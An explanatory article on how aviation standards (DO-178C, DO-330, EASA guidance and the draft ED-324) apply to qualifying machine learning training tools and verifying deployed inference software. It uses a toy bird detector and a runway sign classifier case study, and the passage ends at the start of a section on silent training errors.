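# Qualifying machine learning training tools and verifying deployed inference software

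## From trained weights to running software, and how aviation qualifies tools

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights. Engineers obtain the weights by training, in which a program runs the function on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A training framework, such as PyTorch or Keras, is the software that does this, and engineers usually run their first tests of the model inside it. Users usually run the model through an inference implementation rather than the framework. An inference implementation is the code, compiled form, settings and hardware that apply the finished weights to new inputs. It may run on a flight computer, on a phone or in a data centre, and it may share almost no code with the framework.

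A chain of software tools converts, shrinks and compiles the trained model before it is deployed, and any of them can alter what the model computes. Anyone who relies on tests from the training framework therefore needs evidence that the deployed version behaves the same way, or close enough for the purpose, and some reason to trust those tools. Civil aviation has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because aircraft software passes through compilers, code generators and automatic test tools before it flies. Its solution is tool qualification, which provides evidence that engineers can trust a tool for a stated use without fully checking its output.

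### A small network on its way to the hardware

A network of two neurons is enough to show what the chain of tools can do. Suppose it has to tell aircraft from birds using two measurements, x₁ and x₂, of an object in the sky. It computes two scores, and the higher one gives the label:

aircraft = 0.560 · x₁ − 0.139 · x₂

bird = −0.460 · x₁ + 0.323 · x₂

The four coefficients are the weights (made-up values, like everything in this example). For an object with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.2, the aircraft score is 0.2542 and the bird score is 0.2506, so the label is "aircraft" by a margin of 0.0036. Real networks have far more weights and many layers, with nonlinear steps between them, but most of their computation is still multiplying and adding.

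The first step is export. Inside the framework, the model exists as program code plus weights in memory, and exporting writes both to a file that other software can read, for example in ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks and runtimes. Export normally preserves the weights, and errors tend to come from other parts of the process. Operations with the same name can have different default settings in the framework and in the software that reads the file, such as how to pad the edge of an image. Some layers behave differently in training and in use, and someone has to switch them over before exporting. The code that prepares the inputs is often in a separate script that is not included in the file. If the training script divided x₂ by ten before feeding the network, and the deployed program omits the division, the network receives 22 instead of 2.2. The scores become −2.498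 and 6.646, so the output is "bird" with high confidence, even though every weight is correct.

Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit number, and many chips multiply such integers much faster. The usual scheme needs two constants, a scale S and a zero point Z. A weight w becomes an integer q between −128 and 127:

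q = round(w / S) + Z

The implementation later reads the integer back as

w ≈ S · (q − Z)

The scale S is the step between neighbouring values that the integers can represent, and the zero point Z is the integer that represents 0. The small network's weights run from −0.460 to 0.560, and 256 integers have 255 steps between them, so S = 1.020 / 255 = 0.004. Z must be −13 so that −0.460 maps to −128 and 0.560 maps to 127.

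| Trained weight | w / S | Stored integer q | Weight read back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.560 | 140 | 127 | 0.560 | 0 |
| −0.139 | −34.75 | −48 | −0.140 | −0.001 |
| −0.460 | −115 | −128 | −0.460 | 0 |
| 0.323 | 80.75 | 68 | 0.324 | +0.001 |

The two extreme weights keep their exact values because they set the scale. Any weight between them can be off by up to half a step, here 0.002. With the weights from the fourth column, the same object scores 0.2520 as an aircraft and 0.2528 as a bird, so the label changes. Two errors of a thousandth caused this change, even though the tool worked as intended.

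A value outside the chosen range changes more. A weight of 0.700 would also be stored as 127 and converted back to 0.560. Engineers can avoid this for weights because they know all of them in advance. But the intermediate results inside a network depend on the input, so engineers have to estimate their range from a sample of data, and an unusual input may produce results outside it. Widening the range as a precaution makes every step coarser.

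After quantization, a compiler turns the network into instructions for a particular chip, rearranging the arithmetic on the way. It may merge two successive multiplications into one, or combine a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction that rounds once where the original code rounded twice. The old and new forms are mathematically equal, but their computed results can differ slightly because of rounding. Rounding also matters one layer down, in the kernels, which are low-level routines that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. A kernel mostly adds up long lists of products, and the order of addition affects the sum in floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractional numbers.

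In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 can give either 0 or 1, depending on the order of addition. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only the even ones just above it. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it rounds their true sum, 16,777,217, to 16,777,216, and adding the third gives 0. If it adds the last two first, it gets exactly −16,777,215, and the final sum is 1. Discrepancies are normally much smaller. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

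A kernel that adds a list of numbers from start to finish uses a different order from one that splits the list among hundreds of parallel threads and then combines their subtotals. Both are correct, but their results can differ in the last digits. This affects networks that sum thousands of products per neuron, but not the bird detector, because each of its scores sums only two products and swapping two numbers never changes their floating-point sum. The difference can change a decision only when the scores are nearly tied.

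Execution is the last step that can change the results. Some accelerator chips round the inputs of a matrix multiplication to fewer digits unless a setting prevents it. A hardware fault can also corrupt a stored number. For example, if the top bit of the integer 68 in the table flips, the integer becomes −60, and the bird weight falls from 0.324 to −0.188.

So a difference between the deployed model and the trained one may be a deliberate approximation, harmless rounding, or a mistake, and engineers often cannot tell which from its size alone. A subtle bug in a converter can shift a score by a thousandth, just as 8-bit rounding did above. To tell these cases apart, engineers need to decide in advance how much difference they will accept and which tools they will trust without checking.

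### Assurance levels and the rule on tools

In aviation, a safety assessment of the aircraft assigns each software item a design assurance level (DAL) based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, typically with the loss of the aircraft and many deaths. Level B covers hazardous failures, which greatly reduce safety margins and cause serious or fatal injuries to a few of those on board. Level C covers major failures, which significantly reduce safety margins or add a lot to the crew's workload. Level D covers minor failures, and level E covers failures that have no effect on safety.

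The level determines how much evidence the developer has to produce. RTCA, an American standards body, published the main standard, DO-178C, in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues it as ED-12C. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. For level C, the tests must run every statement in the code at least once. For level B they must also take every decision both ways, and for level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change its outcome.

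Much of this work is repetitive, so developers use tools for it wherever they can. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and the team relies on its output without verifying it as the standard would otherwise demand. A text editor doesn't need qualification because it doesn't replace a required process. Neither does a code generator if engineers review and test everything it produces as they would handwritten code. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice for developers of safety-critical systems, who can either verify what a tool generates or use a qualified tool.

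The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and writes the EU's technical rules for aviation, applies the same reasoning to tools that contain AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs in a safety-related activity without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified in proportion to the risk.

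DO-178C classifies tools that need qualification by the damage they could do. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so a fault in the tool could put an error into the aircraft. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could, at worst, fail to detect an existing error.

Criterion 2 concerns how much a team claims on the basis of a verification tool's output. For example, a program analyser might prove that no division in the code can have zero as its divisor. If the team uses the proof only to complete that item in its code review, the analyser meets criterion 3. If the team also uses the proof to justify leaving out protective code, or dropping tests that use extreme inputs to try to provoke a division by zero, the same analyser falls under criterion 2, because the team now relies on it for more than the check it automates.

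The criterion and the DAL of the airborne software together give the tool qualification level, or TQL, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5:

| DAL of the airborne software | Criterion 1: output becomes part of the airborne software | Criterion 2: automates verification and justifies dropping other verification or development work | Criterion 3: could only fail to detect an error |
|---|---|---|---|
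| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The table has no row for level E because DO-178C sets no further requirements for such software. Requirements for tools that can insert an error drop by one level with each step down in DAL, while those for tools that can only miss an error are light even when lives depend on the software. The reason seems to be that a missed error does harm only if someone has already made it and every other check misses it too, whereas a faulty code generator can cause harm on its own.

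### What qualification involves

DO-330, the companion standard, specifies the evidence for each level. At TQL-5, the least demanding level, the tool's user first writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool has to do on the particular project. They cover the functions in use, the inputs and outputs, the computer and operating system, and the known limitations. The user then installs the tool in that environment and tests it against the requirements. The user also has to validate the requirements by confirming that a tool that meets them would justify skipping the manual work. These steps are most of the work at TQL-5. Nobody has to examine the tool's internals or learn how its maker wrote it, so projects can qualify ordinary commercial products at this level.

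For TQL-1, the user needs all of this plus evidence from the tool's development. The developer must supply plans, detailed tool requirements, a design and source code, with reviews that trace each of them to the one before. Tests of the tool must reach the same depth of code coverage as tests of level A airborne software, and someone other than the author must do many of the checks. The coverage requirement drops to every decision for TQL-2 and every statement for TQL-3, and TQL-4 has none.

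Under this rule, projects seldom qualify compilers, even though they are among the most critical tools. A compiler's output is the airborne software, so a compiler appears to meet criterion 1, which would mean TQL-1 for level A. But DO-178C calls for projects to run their requirements-based tests on the compiled program, so the tests check the compiler's output along with the programmer's work. A compiler is considered acceptable for a given product once that product has passed verification. For level A, engineers must also verify any machine code the compiler produces that does not trace directly to the source code.

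A code generator turns a graphical design into source code, and its main benefit is that the team can skip reviewing that code against the design. To skip the review, the team has to qualify the generator, at TQL-1 for level A software. Ansys sells its SCADE generator, KCG, with qualification evidence for TQL-1. A coverage analyser, which is a test tool, reports which parts of the code the tests have run. If it is wrong, the team may believe its testing is complete when it is not, but the analyser cannot introduce errors into the airborne code. It therefore meets criterion 3, and TQL-5, the least demanding level, suffices at every DAL.

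Vendors often sell a qualification kit with such a tool. According to Tietz and colleagues, a kit may include descriptions of the tool's functions, user instructions, lists of error messages, requirements and test reports. The tool's user is still fully responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification is valid only for one specific application. If a competitor has already qualified the tool for another aircraft, that is encouraging, but the project still has to qualify it again.

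Tietz and colleagues, who work on aircraft systems at the University of Stuttgart, also looked at why general-purpose modelling tools are so hard to qualify. They blame broad functionality, tangled dependencies between components, programming languages that are hard to analyse, and behaviour that is not deterministic. They propose stripping a modelling tool down to its essentials and rewriting it in Ada, a language well suited to proof. They regard determinism, the same output for the same input, as a precondition for qualification because, they argue, nobody can show full test coverage of a program whose path varies from run to run. These problems apply at least as well to modern training frameworks. Whether a training framework needs qualification at all is disputed, and the answer depends on whether its output counts as verified.

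### The W-shaped life cycle

DO-178C is designed for software that people write from requirements. Engineers usually draw the process as a V. They refine requirements into design and code down the left side, then test the code against the design and the finished system against the requirements up the right side. A trained network fits this process poorly because its behavior depends mostly on weights that are learned in training rather than written by engineers.

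In a joint project that ended in March 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing machine-learning avionics, developed a W-shaped alternative to the V. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps and reports on a second project, which examined a network for spotting other air traffic visually.

The first V begins with requirements for the machine learning component. Before training, engineers assemble separate datasets for training, validation and final evaluation. They also choose which network designs to try, which metric to compare them by, and what software and hardware to train on. They then repeatedly train and validate models until they select the best one. On the ascending side of the V, they evaluate that model on a test dataset that was not used for training or validation. They estimate how well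 it will perform on new inputs and pass the failures they find to the safety assessment.

At that point the team has a verified model but no software it can install. The second V starts with implementation, which covers every step needed to run the model on the operational hardware. For the small network above, those steps are export, quantization and compilation. The team then verifies the inference model. Part of this is ordinary software work, such as measuring execution time and memory use, and the rest concerns accuracy. Cima and colleagues point out that if a team's accuracy guarantees come from the trained model, it has to understand how implementation affected that model before it can apply them to the inference model. To complete the W, an independent review confirms that the team used its data correctly throughout, and the team then verifies the component against the requirements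 set at the start of the first V.

A team can satisfy the accuracy part either by repeating the evaluation on the operational hardware or by showing that the implementation reproduces the trained model closely enough for the earlier evaluation to remain valid. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test set needs careful control, because it can invalidate the guarantees about unseen inputs. A team that repeats the evaluation, adjusting its quantization each time until the test score recovers, seems to run this risk.

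The same report states that the platform on which engineers develop a network has an influence that "goes beyond writing and compiling source code". A programmer's workstation has little effect on the content of a conventional program, because the programmer writes the code and others can read it. A training framework, however, computes the network's weights, and a reviewer cannot tell whether a weight is right by reading it.

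EASA built the W into its guidance. Its first concept paper on machine learning listed almost the same steps, with separate chapters on implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model. A second issue followed in March 2024 and a proposed third issue in June 2026. None of these papers is binding, but two sets of documents now in preparation are meant to give their content more weight.

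### ED-324 and the EASA proposals in December 2026

ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is a joint EUROCAE and SAE International standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an August 2025 Federal Aviation Administration meeting, describes the seventh draft. The slides start from a gap in the existing standards: engineers can trace conventional source code to the function it serves, but not a design that a machine has learned from data.

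The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, and only models that finish training before they enter service. It goes no higher than DAL C, or the corresponding levels for ground-based air traffic control systems. The usual hazard assessment still comes first, and if it puts a function at level A or B, the developer cannot use ED-324 for that function. Within those limits, the standard applies to both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It does not cover information security or human factors.

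If the DO-178C table applies unchanged, the cap at level C means that a tool whose output becomes part of such a system needs TQL-3 at most, and every other tool needs TQL-5. The first issue would therefore not require the most expensive kind of tool qualification.

The draft also defines the unit that the developer has to assure, the machine learning constituent, as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, whether in software or hardware. This would include the bird detector's forgotten division by ten, so an assurance process would have a fair chance of catching it. In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software like any other, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also state that safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds with an accepted rate of error. The two statements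 are slightly at odds, but they are compatible if "correct" means that the implementation meets its stated thresholds. Whether a model qualifies then depends mostly on which thresholds are chosen.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE began a public consultation that August. At that point the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. As of early December, it still appears to be unpublished. A volume of supporting information, a set of worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, are targeted for June 2027.

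EASA's proposals are further from completion. On 10 November 2025 the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to comply. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The text is generic and does not yet amend the rules for any specific field, such as aircraft design or air traffic control.

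Its scope differs from that of ED-324. As Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported, it covers both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which works without labelled examples. It also limits its scope by the role of the human, applying to systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or team up with them (Level 2). It leaves advanced automation, reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

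Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. Six months later, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027.

A second proposal would incorporate the generic framework into the rules for individual fields of aviation. The same plan scheduled consultation on this proposal for the first quarter of 2026, but that did not happen. By 2 December 2026, EASA's list of public consultations showed three notices of proposed amendment for the year, covering aerodromes, environmental standards and large aeroplanes, and none concerned AI.

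Thus, for a manufacturer that wants to certify a neural network in December 2026, DO-178C and DO-330 are in force, but the rest is still in draft. EASA anticipated this interim period in its first concept paper and said it might apply the guidance to individual projects through a certification review item, the document in which the agency and an applicant settle a question that existing rules leave open.

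## A runway sign classifier and the question of qualifying the training framework

A manufacturer that doesn't want to wait for ED-324 can try to certify a neural network under existing standards. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried this with a prototype that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) concludes that such a system can reach level C, although nobody had qualified the software that trained its networks. The argument depends on where the researchers place training in the development process, and it leaves open whether a framework such as PyTorch needs to be qualified as a tool.

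### Two networks and a monitor

The classifier takes images from a forward-facing camera and reports the class of each sign and its bounding box, a rectangle that marks the sign's position in the image. Its assurance level depends on its use. A version that only informs the pilot is level D, because the pilot still watches the signs. A version that triggers a cockpit warning or applies the brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission is level C. On an aircraft that taxis by itself, the level would be B or A. The 2023 study covers the warning system.

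It builds on a level D prototype from *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel. They found no public dataset of airport signs, so they wrote a script that moved a virtual camera around four airports in the FlightGear simulator and recorded the true position of the sign in each image. They kept 500 of about 1,000 images and added about 50 frames from online videos of taxiing aircraft. They trained YOLOv2, a compact object detection network, in MATLAB. The network had to detect more than 95% of the signs correctly, and it detected more than 99% in tests on a PC.

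For level C, the group added a second network and made it as different from the first as they could. It is a Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them, whereas YOLOv2 does both in one pass. A different person built it in Python with PyTorch. Its training images came from another simulator, X-Plane, and the group kept the two datasets in separate repositories so that images could not leak from one to the other. The requirements also specify different hardware and different people to verify each network. On its own test images, the Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100%.

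A safety monitor compares the two outputs. If both networks report the same class and their boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes of the same size are offset sideways by half their width, they share half a box and together cover one and a half, so their IoU is 1/3. The monitor would accept this pair because its threshold is 0.32.

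Dmitriev and colleagues chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They measured the overlaps on the FlightGear test images and fitted a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.66. They give a standard deviation of 0.54, but that is impossible for values between 0 and 1, and the fitted curve implies about 0.15. On that curve, about 2% of overlaps fall below the threshold, which is a rough estimate of how often the monitor will withhold an output because the boxes diverge. They don't report how many wrong outputs the monitor would stop, which seems more important for a safety monitor.

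### The trained network as low-level requirements

DO-178C expects developers to refine high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. Each piece of code has to trace back to a requirement, and tests have to cover both the requirements and the code. In a neural network, nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Code coverage is easy to achieve, but testers learn very little from it, because the program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single random image can execute every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

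The group avoids this with an approach from *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021). Training takes place at system level, before the software process begins, and the software team receives the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. The approach follows an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, in which system engineers supply a design model and the software team implements it.

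For the bird detector in the previous section, the line "aircraft = 0.560 · x₁ − 0.139 · x₂" would be a low-level requirement. A programmer can write code from it and a reviewer can check the code against it, but the reviewer still can't tell why the weight is 0.560 and not 0.460. This does not matter at level D, because DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements start at level C.

The group also considered treating the weights as parameter data, DO-178C's category for configuration tables and databases that engineers load separately from the code. They rejected this because the standard would then require them to verify all behaviour that results from the data, which they judged feasible for a small table but impossible for a large network.

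This choice also determines how the tool rule applies. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software. In the Munich workflow, MATLAB and PyTorch produce requirements, and the software team produces the code. On this reading, Criterion 1 doesn't cover the frameworks, just as it doesn't cover a word processor used to write requirements. But engineers can read the requirements they type, whereas no one can review the roughly 40 million weights in a Faster R-CNN of this kind. Those weights also end up on the aircraft, either exactly or after rounding, so if a fault corrupts them during training, the corruption reaches the aircraft too. The workflow may be a fair reading of DO-331, but it doesn't reduce the harm a faulty framework could do.

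Low-level requirements come into scope at level C. The 2023 study examines 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It omits those for source code, planning and other processes that machine learning hardly affects. The summary by Dmitriev and colleagues attributes the objectives to DO-178C and DO-330, but those listed come from DO-178C and DO-331, and none concerns tools.

| How the group met the objectives | Number | What they cover |
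|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14 | Reviews of the written requirements, network designs and test procedures; tests of the trained networks |
| On the trained model only | 4 | Tests of the executable code against the low-level requirements, and reviews of those tests |
| By appeal to the two-network architecture | 5 | Traceability of the low-level requirements, and test coverage |

The detailed analysis supports only four of the five arguments from architecture. The fifth concerns the objective for test coverage of how software components exchange data and control one another. The group wrote that ordinary methods could meet this objective, but left the work out of the study.

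The four objectives in the middle row concern the executable code that would fly on the aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues name the back-to-back test as a suitable method, in which engineers run the executable and the trained model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They did not do this test and tested the trained models instead, because they had judged that putting the network on its target hardware was ordinary software work.

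This is the weakest step in the study. If the trained network is the requirement, DO-178C calls for comparing the executable with it at level C, and tests of the network alone cannot replace that comparison. The bird detector changed its answer even though the quantization tool had worked correctly. European guidance also treats the transformation between training and use as specific to machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an EASA objective, LM-06, for developers to document every such transformation and show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour.

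The architectural argument relies on an established practice that allows two sufficiently independent components to each have a lower assurance level than the function they jointly provide, so both networks drop from level C to level D. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a machine learning component is part of a larger system. This may not rule out a reduction based on redundancy, which is a stronger argument, but an applicant could not assume that the lower level would be accepted.

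### Verifying the trained network instead of the framework

The study implies that the training framework doesn't need to be qualified, because engineers verify the trained network afterwards. On this view, the framework should be exempt just as a compiler is, since the project tests the compiler's output anyway.

The comparison between training and compiling is limited. A compiler translates source code that specifies what the program should do at every step, so if a test fails, an engineer can compare the machine code with the source. Training has no such reference, because its purpose is to find weights that nobody knew beforehand. The result can only be checked against example images labeled with the right answers, so the verification is statistical.

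How much a statistical test can prove depends on the number of examples. Suppose a network gets n independent test images right and none wrong. The highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The level D study set aside 150 of its 500 synthetic images (30%) for testing. Even with no errors on those 150 images, the true error rate could still be 2%. With no errors on the 50 real images, it could be 6%. Supporting a claim of one error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images, all classified correctly and representative of what the aircraft will meet. The group wrote that it wanted to demonstrate the concept, not to test exhaustively.

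The calculation also assumes that the test images played no part in development. The level D study did not meet this assumption, because Dmitriev and colleagues examined the failures on the test set, improved the training data and repeated the cycle until the network passed. Cima and colleagues warned about this kind of repeated evaluation. To rely on the final score, a team would need to measure it on a fresh set of images.

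An average can also hide a weakness in one condition. The 2023 study lists 552 images, of which 48 show snow. If each image held one sign, a network that missed half of the signs in snow and found all the others would score 95.7%, enough to meet a requirement of 95%. A framework fault that reduced performance on only one kind of image could therefore go undetected. Separate requirements for each condition would help, but they would need many more images.

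The same software often does both the training and the testing, which can hide faults. Suppose a library routine shifts every image by a few pixels when it shrinks it. The network is trained and tested on shifted images, so its score looks normal. The fault appears only when the flight computer shrinks the images correctly. In its September 2026 paper, EASA made the exemption for AI-based tools conditional on full and independent verification of their outputs. If the same condition applied to training frameworks, a test inside the framework would hardly count as independent.

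Running the final test on the deployed implementation would solve most of this. If a team instead uses test results from the framework as certification evidence, the framework becomes a verification tool under criterion 3 or possibly criterion 2. At level C, both criteria require only TQL-5, which seems achievable even for PyTorch because nobody has to examine its internals. So the case against qualifying the framework as a producer of airborne code looks reasonable to me only with a large, untouched set of test images and a final test outside the framework, and the Munich prototype had neither.

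### Qualifying the framework itself

Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*. They reviewed DO-330's tool classification and DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. They propose extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage training data and tools that train models. EUROCAE lists Fateh Kaakai of Thales as one of the two chairs of the group writing the new standard, ED-324.

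They also suggest that qualifying these tools could partly compensate for known gaps in verification. DO-178C itself provides a good argument for this. The standard waives qualification only if the team verifies the tool's output as it would otherwise have to. For a trained network, the team can't do all of that verification, because nobody can trace the weights to requirements or measure coverage meaningfully. Greater confidence in the tool could make up for some of what is missing.

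It is less clear what qualification would have to prove. According to AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, qualification gives assurance that a tool performs a process as well as a person would. But no person computes 40 million weights by hand, so new criteria would need another definition of correct training. They might require that the framework's gradients, which determine how each weight changes, match the mathematical derivatives within a stated tolerance. They might also require that the framework use every training image as often as specified, and that the file it saves contain the weights the team evaluated. Engineers can test whether a framework meets these requirements without knowing in advance what the network should learn.

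The effort needed to qualify a training framework depends on the network's level. If frameworks fell under criterion 1, a level C network would require TQL-3, and one reduced to level D by the architecture would require TQL-4. Even TQL-4 needs detailed tool requirements and tests against them. PyTorch has well over a thousand operations and was not written from aviation-style requirements, so someone would have to reconstruct the requirements for every operation in use. TQL-3 adds reviews of the design and source code, and tests that run every statement. Much of the arithmetic happens in Nvidia's libraries, whose source code is not public, so a project could not produce this evidence without Nvidia's help. TQL-2 and TQL-1 would require even deeper test coverage of the same code.

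PyTorch also has a new release every few months, and qualification applies to one version in one use. This is a limited obstacle, because a project trains its final model once and can keep the same version of the framework for as long as needed. It would miss later bug fixes, though, and it would have to review the faults users have already reported and decide which ones affect its model. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that if the project moved to a newer version, EASA's guidance would require an analysis of which assurance objectives the change affects.

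A smaller tool would be easier to qualify. YOLOv2 needs only a few kinds of operation, chiefly convolution, normalisation, pooling and a simple nonlinear function, plus the code that computes gradients and updates weights. A team could write a training program with just these functions, much as Tietz and colleagues proposed reducing a modelling tool to its essential functions. This might work for a small network on ordinary processors, but it would be slow for a large one, and the team would lose the testing that PyTorch gets from its many users.

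The benefit may also be modest, because a flawless framework will still fit a model to bad data. When Dmitriev and colleagues investigated their failed tests, the most common causes were too few training images for a particular condition and errors in the simulator setup that put the true boxes in slightly the wrong place. Neither was a fault in MATLAB's training code, but the misplaced boxes did come from a tool, the group's own image generator. It labelled both the training images and the synthetic test images, so a consistent labelling error could have left the score unchanged.

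This suggests qualifying the data tools first. They are smaller than a training framework, their correct output is easier to define, and engineers can check a sample by eye. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote a program called DataTrace, which links each image to the data requirements it serves and shows how many images cover each requirement. People currently review those links by sampling. The group already intends to qualify data traceability tools to reduce this manual work, which is the usual reason for qualifying a tool under DO-178C.

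### Two frameworks as a check on each other

The sign classifier also offers a way to tolerate a faulty framework without qualifying it. Dmitriev and colleagues list using different training frameworks as one way to reduce the risk of common errors. Suppose a bug in PyTorch causes the Faster R-CNN to mistake some holding-position signs for ordinary information signs. MATLAB is unlikely to have the same bug, so YOLOv2 should still classify them correctly, and the monitor will block the output. This check continues in service, unlike a test campaign, and covers inputs that no tester thought of.

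The value of using two networks depends on how often both make the same mistake. If each misreads one sign in 100 and their errors are independent, both will misread the same sign once in 10,000. If a tenth of one network's errors are also errors of the other, the figure rises to once in 1,000. The study does not measure how often the networks' errors coincide, since its overlap statistics show only how closely the boxes agree.

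The two networks will probably share some errors. Fog and glare make a sign harder to read for any network. Both networks learned mainly from simulated images that follow the same written requirements, so a condition missing from the requirements could be missing from both sets of images. The frameworks may also share code. On Nvidia graphics chips, MATLAB and PyTorch both use cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines, so a bug there could affect both despite the different programming languages. The requirement for different hardware would help in operation only if the team also trained the networks on different hardware.

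The monitor also cannot detect when both networks miss a sign, because their outputs then agree. When it blocks an output, the pilot loses a warning, which is acceptable if the pilot is watching the signs anyway. An aircraft that taxis by itself would need some other safe response, such as stopping, and might stop often if the system withheld even 2% of its outputs.

Using two frameworks protects well against a bug in only one of them, which is the main kind of fault that framework qualification would address. It does little against faults in shared data or libraries. It also roughly doubles the development work, since it requires two datasets, two networks and two teams, but the extra work is probably still less than qualifying PyTorch at TQL-3 would take.

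### What the regulators and ED-324 require of training tools

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, objective LM-03 in EASA's guidance requires developers to identify the training environment, including its hardware and software libraries. They have to qualify it only if they claim certification credit for it, for example by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed model that goes into service. Under this approach, the Munich group would not have to qualify PyTorch or MATLAB for training, but it would have to supply the target-hardware evidence it left out.

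The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, dated June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. A simulator often supplies both the situations and the rewards in this kind of training, so a fault in the simulator can directly train the model to behave wrongly. The case for qualifying training tools therefore seems stronger for reinforcement learning than for a network that learns from a fixed set of labelled images.

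The ED-324 draft resembles the Munich workflow in that, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it puts machine learning in its own layer between the system and its software and hardware items, and leaves DO-178C unchanged below that layer. Engineers train the model in this layer, then verify that the datasets and the trained model meet their requirements. However, the draft also requires them to make sure that the model's performance survives the later implementation. According to the draft, they can assess this only in the integrated system or software, not in each item separately. The August 2025 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE do not mention the qualification of training tools.

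The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different concern, that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This approach puts less weight on the training framework and more on the final tests.

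The FAA has already agreed on a method of compliance for one neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. In its initial submission, Collins described the training data, procedure and tools, and included test results for the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not mention any qualification of the training tools.

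## Silent errors in training software and hardware

The dispute over qualifying PyTorch matters mainly if training tools make errors that later tests miss. Engineers call these silent errors. Training finishes without crashing, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) falls much as it should, but the resulting model, though plausible, is not the one they specified. The best-documented cases come from large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and often train for weeks on thousands of chips.

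### A wrong average in widely used libraries

A training framework normally processes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss and updates the weights once. Large batches give steadier updates but may not fit in a chip's memory. Gradient accumulation avoids this problem by processing several small batches in turn, adding up their gradients and updating the weights only after the last one. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of four batches of 8, for an effective batch of 32. Apart from rounding, the update should be the same as for a single batch of 32.

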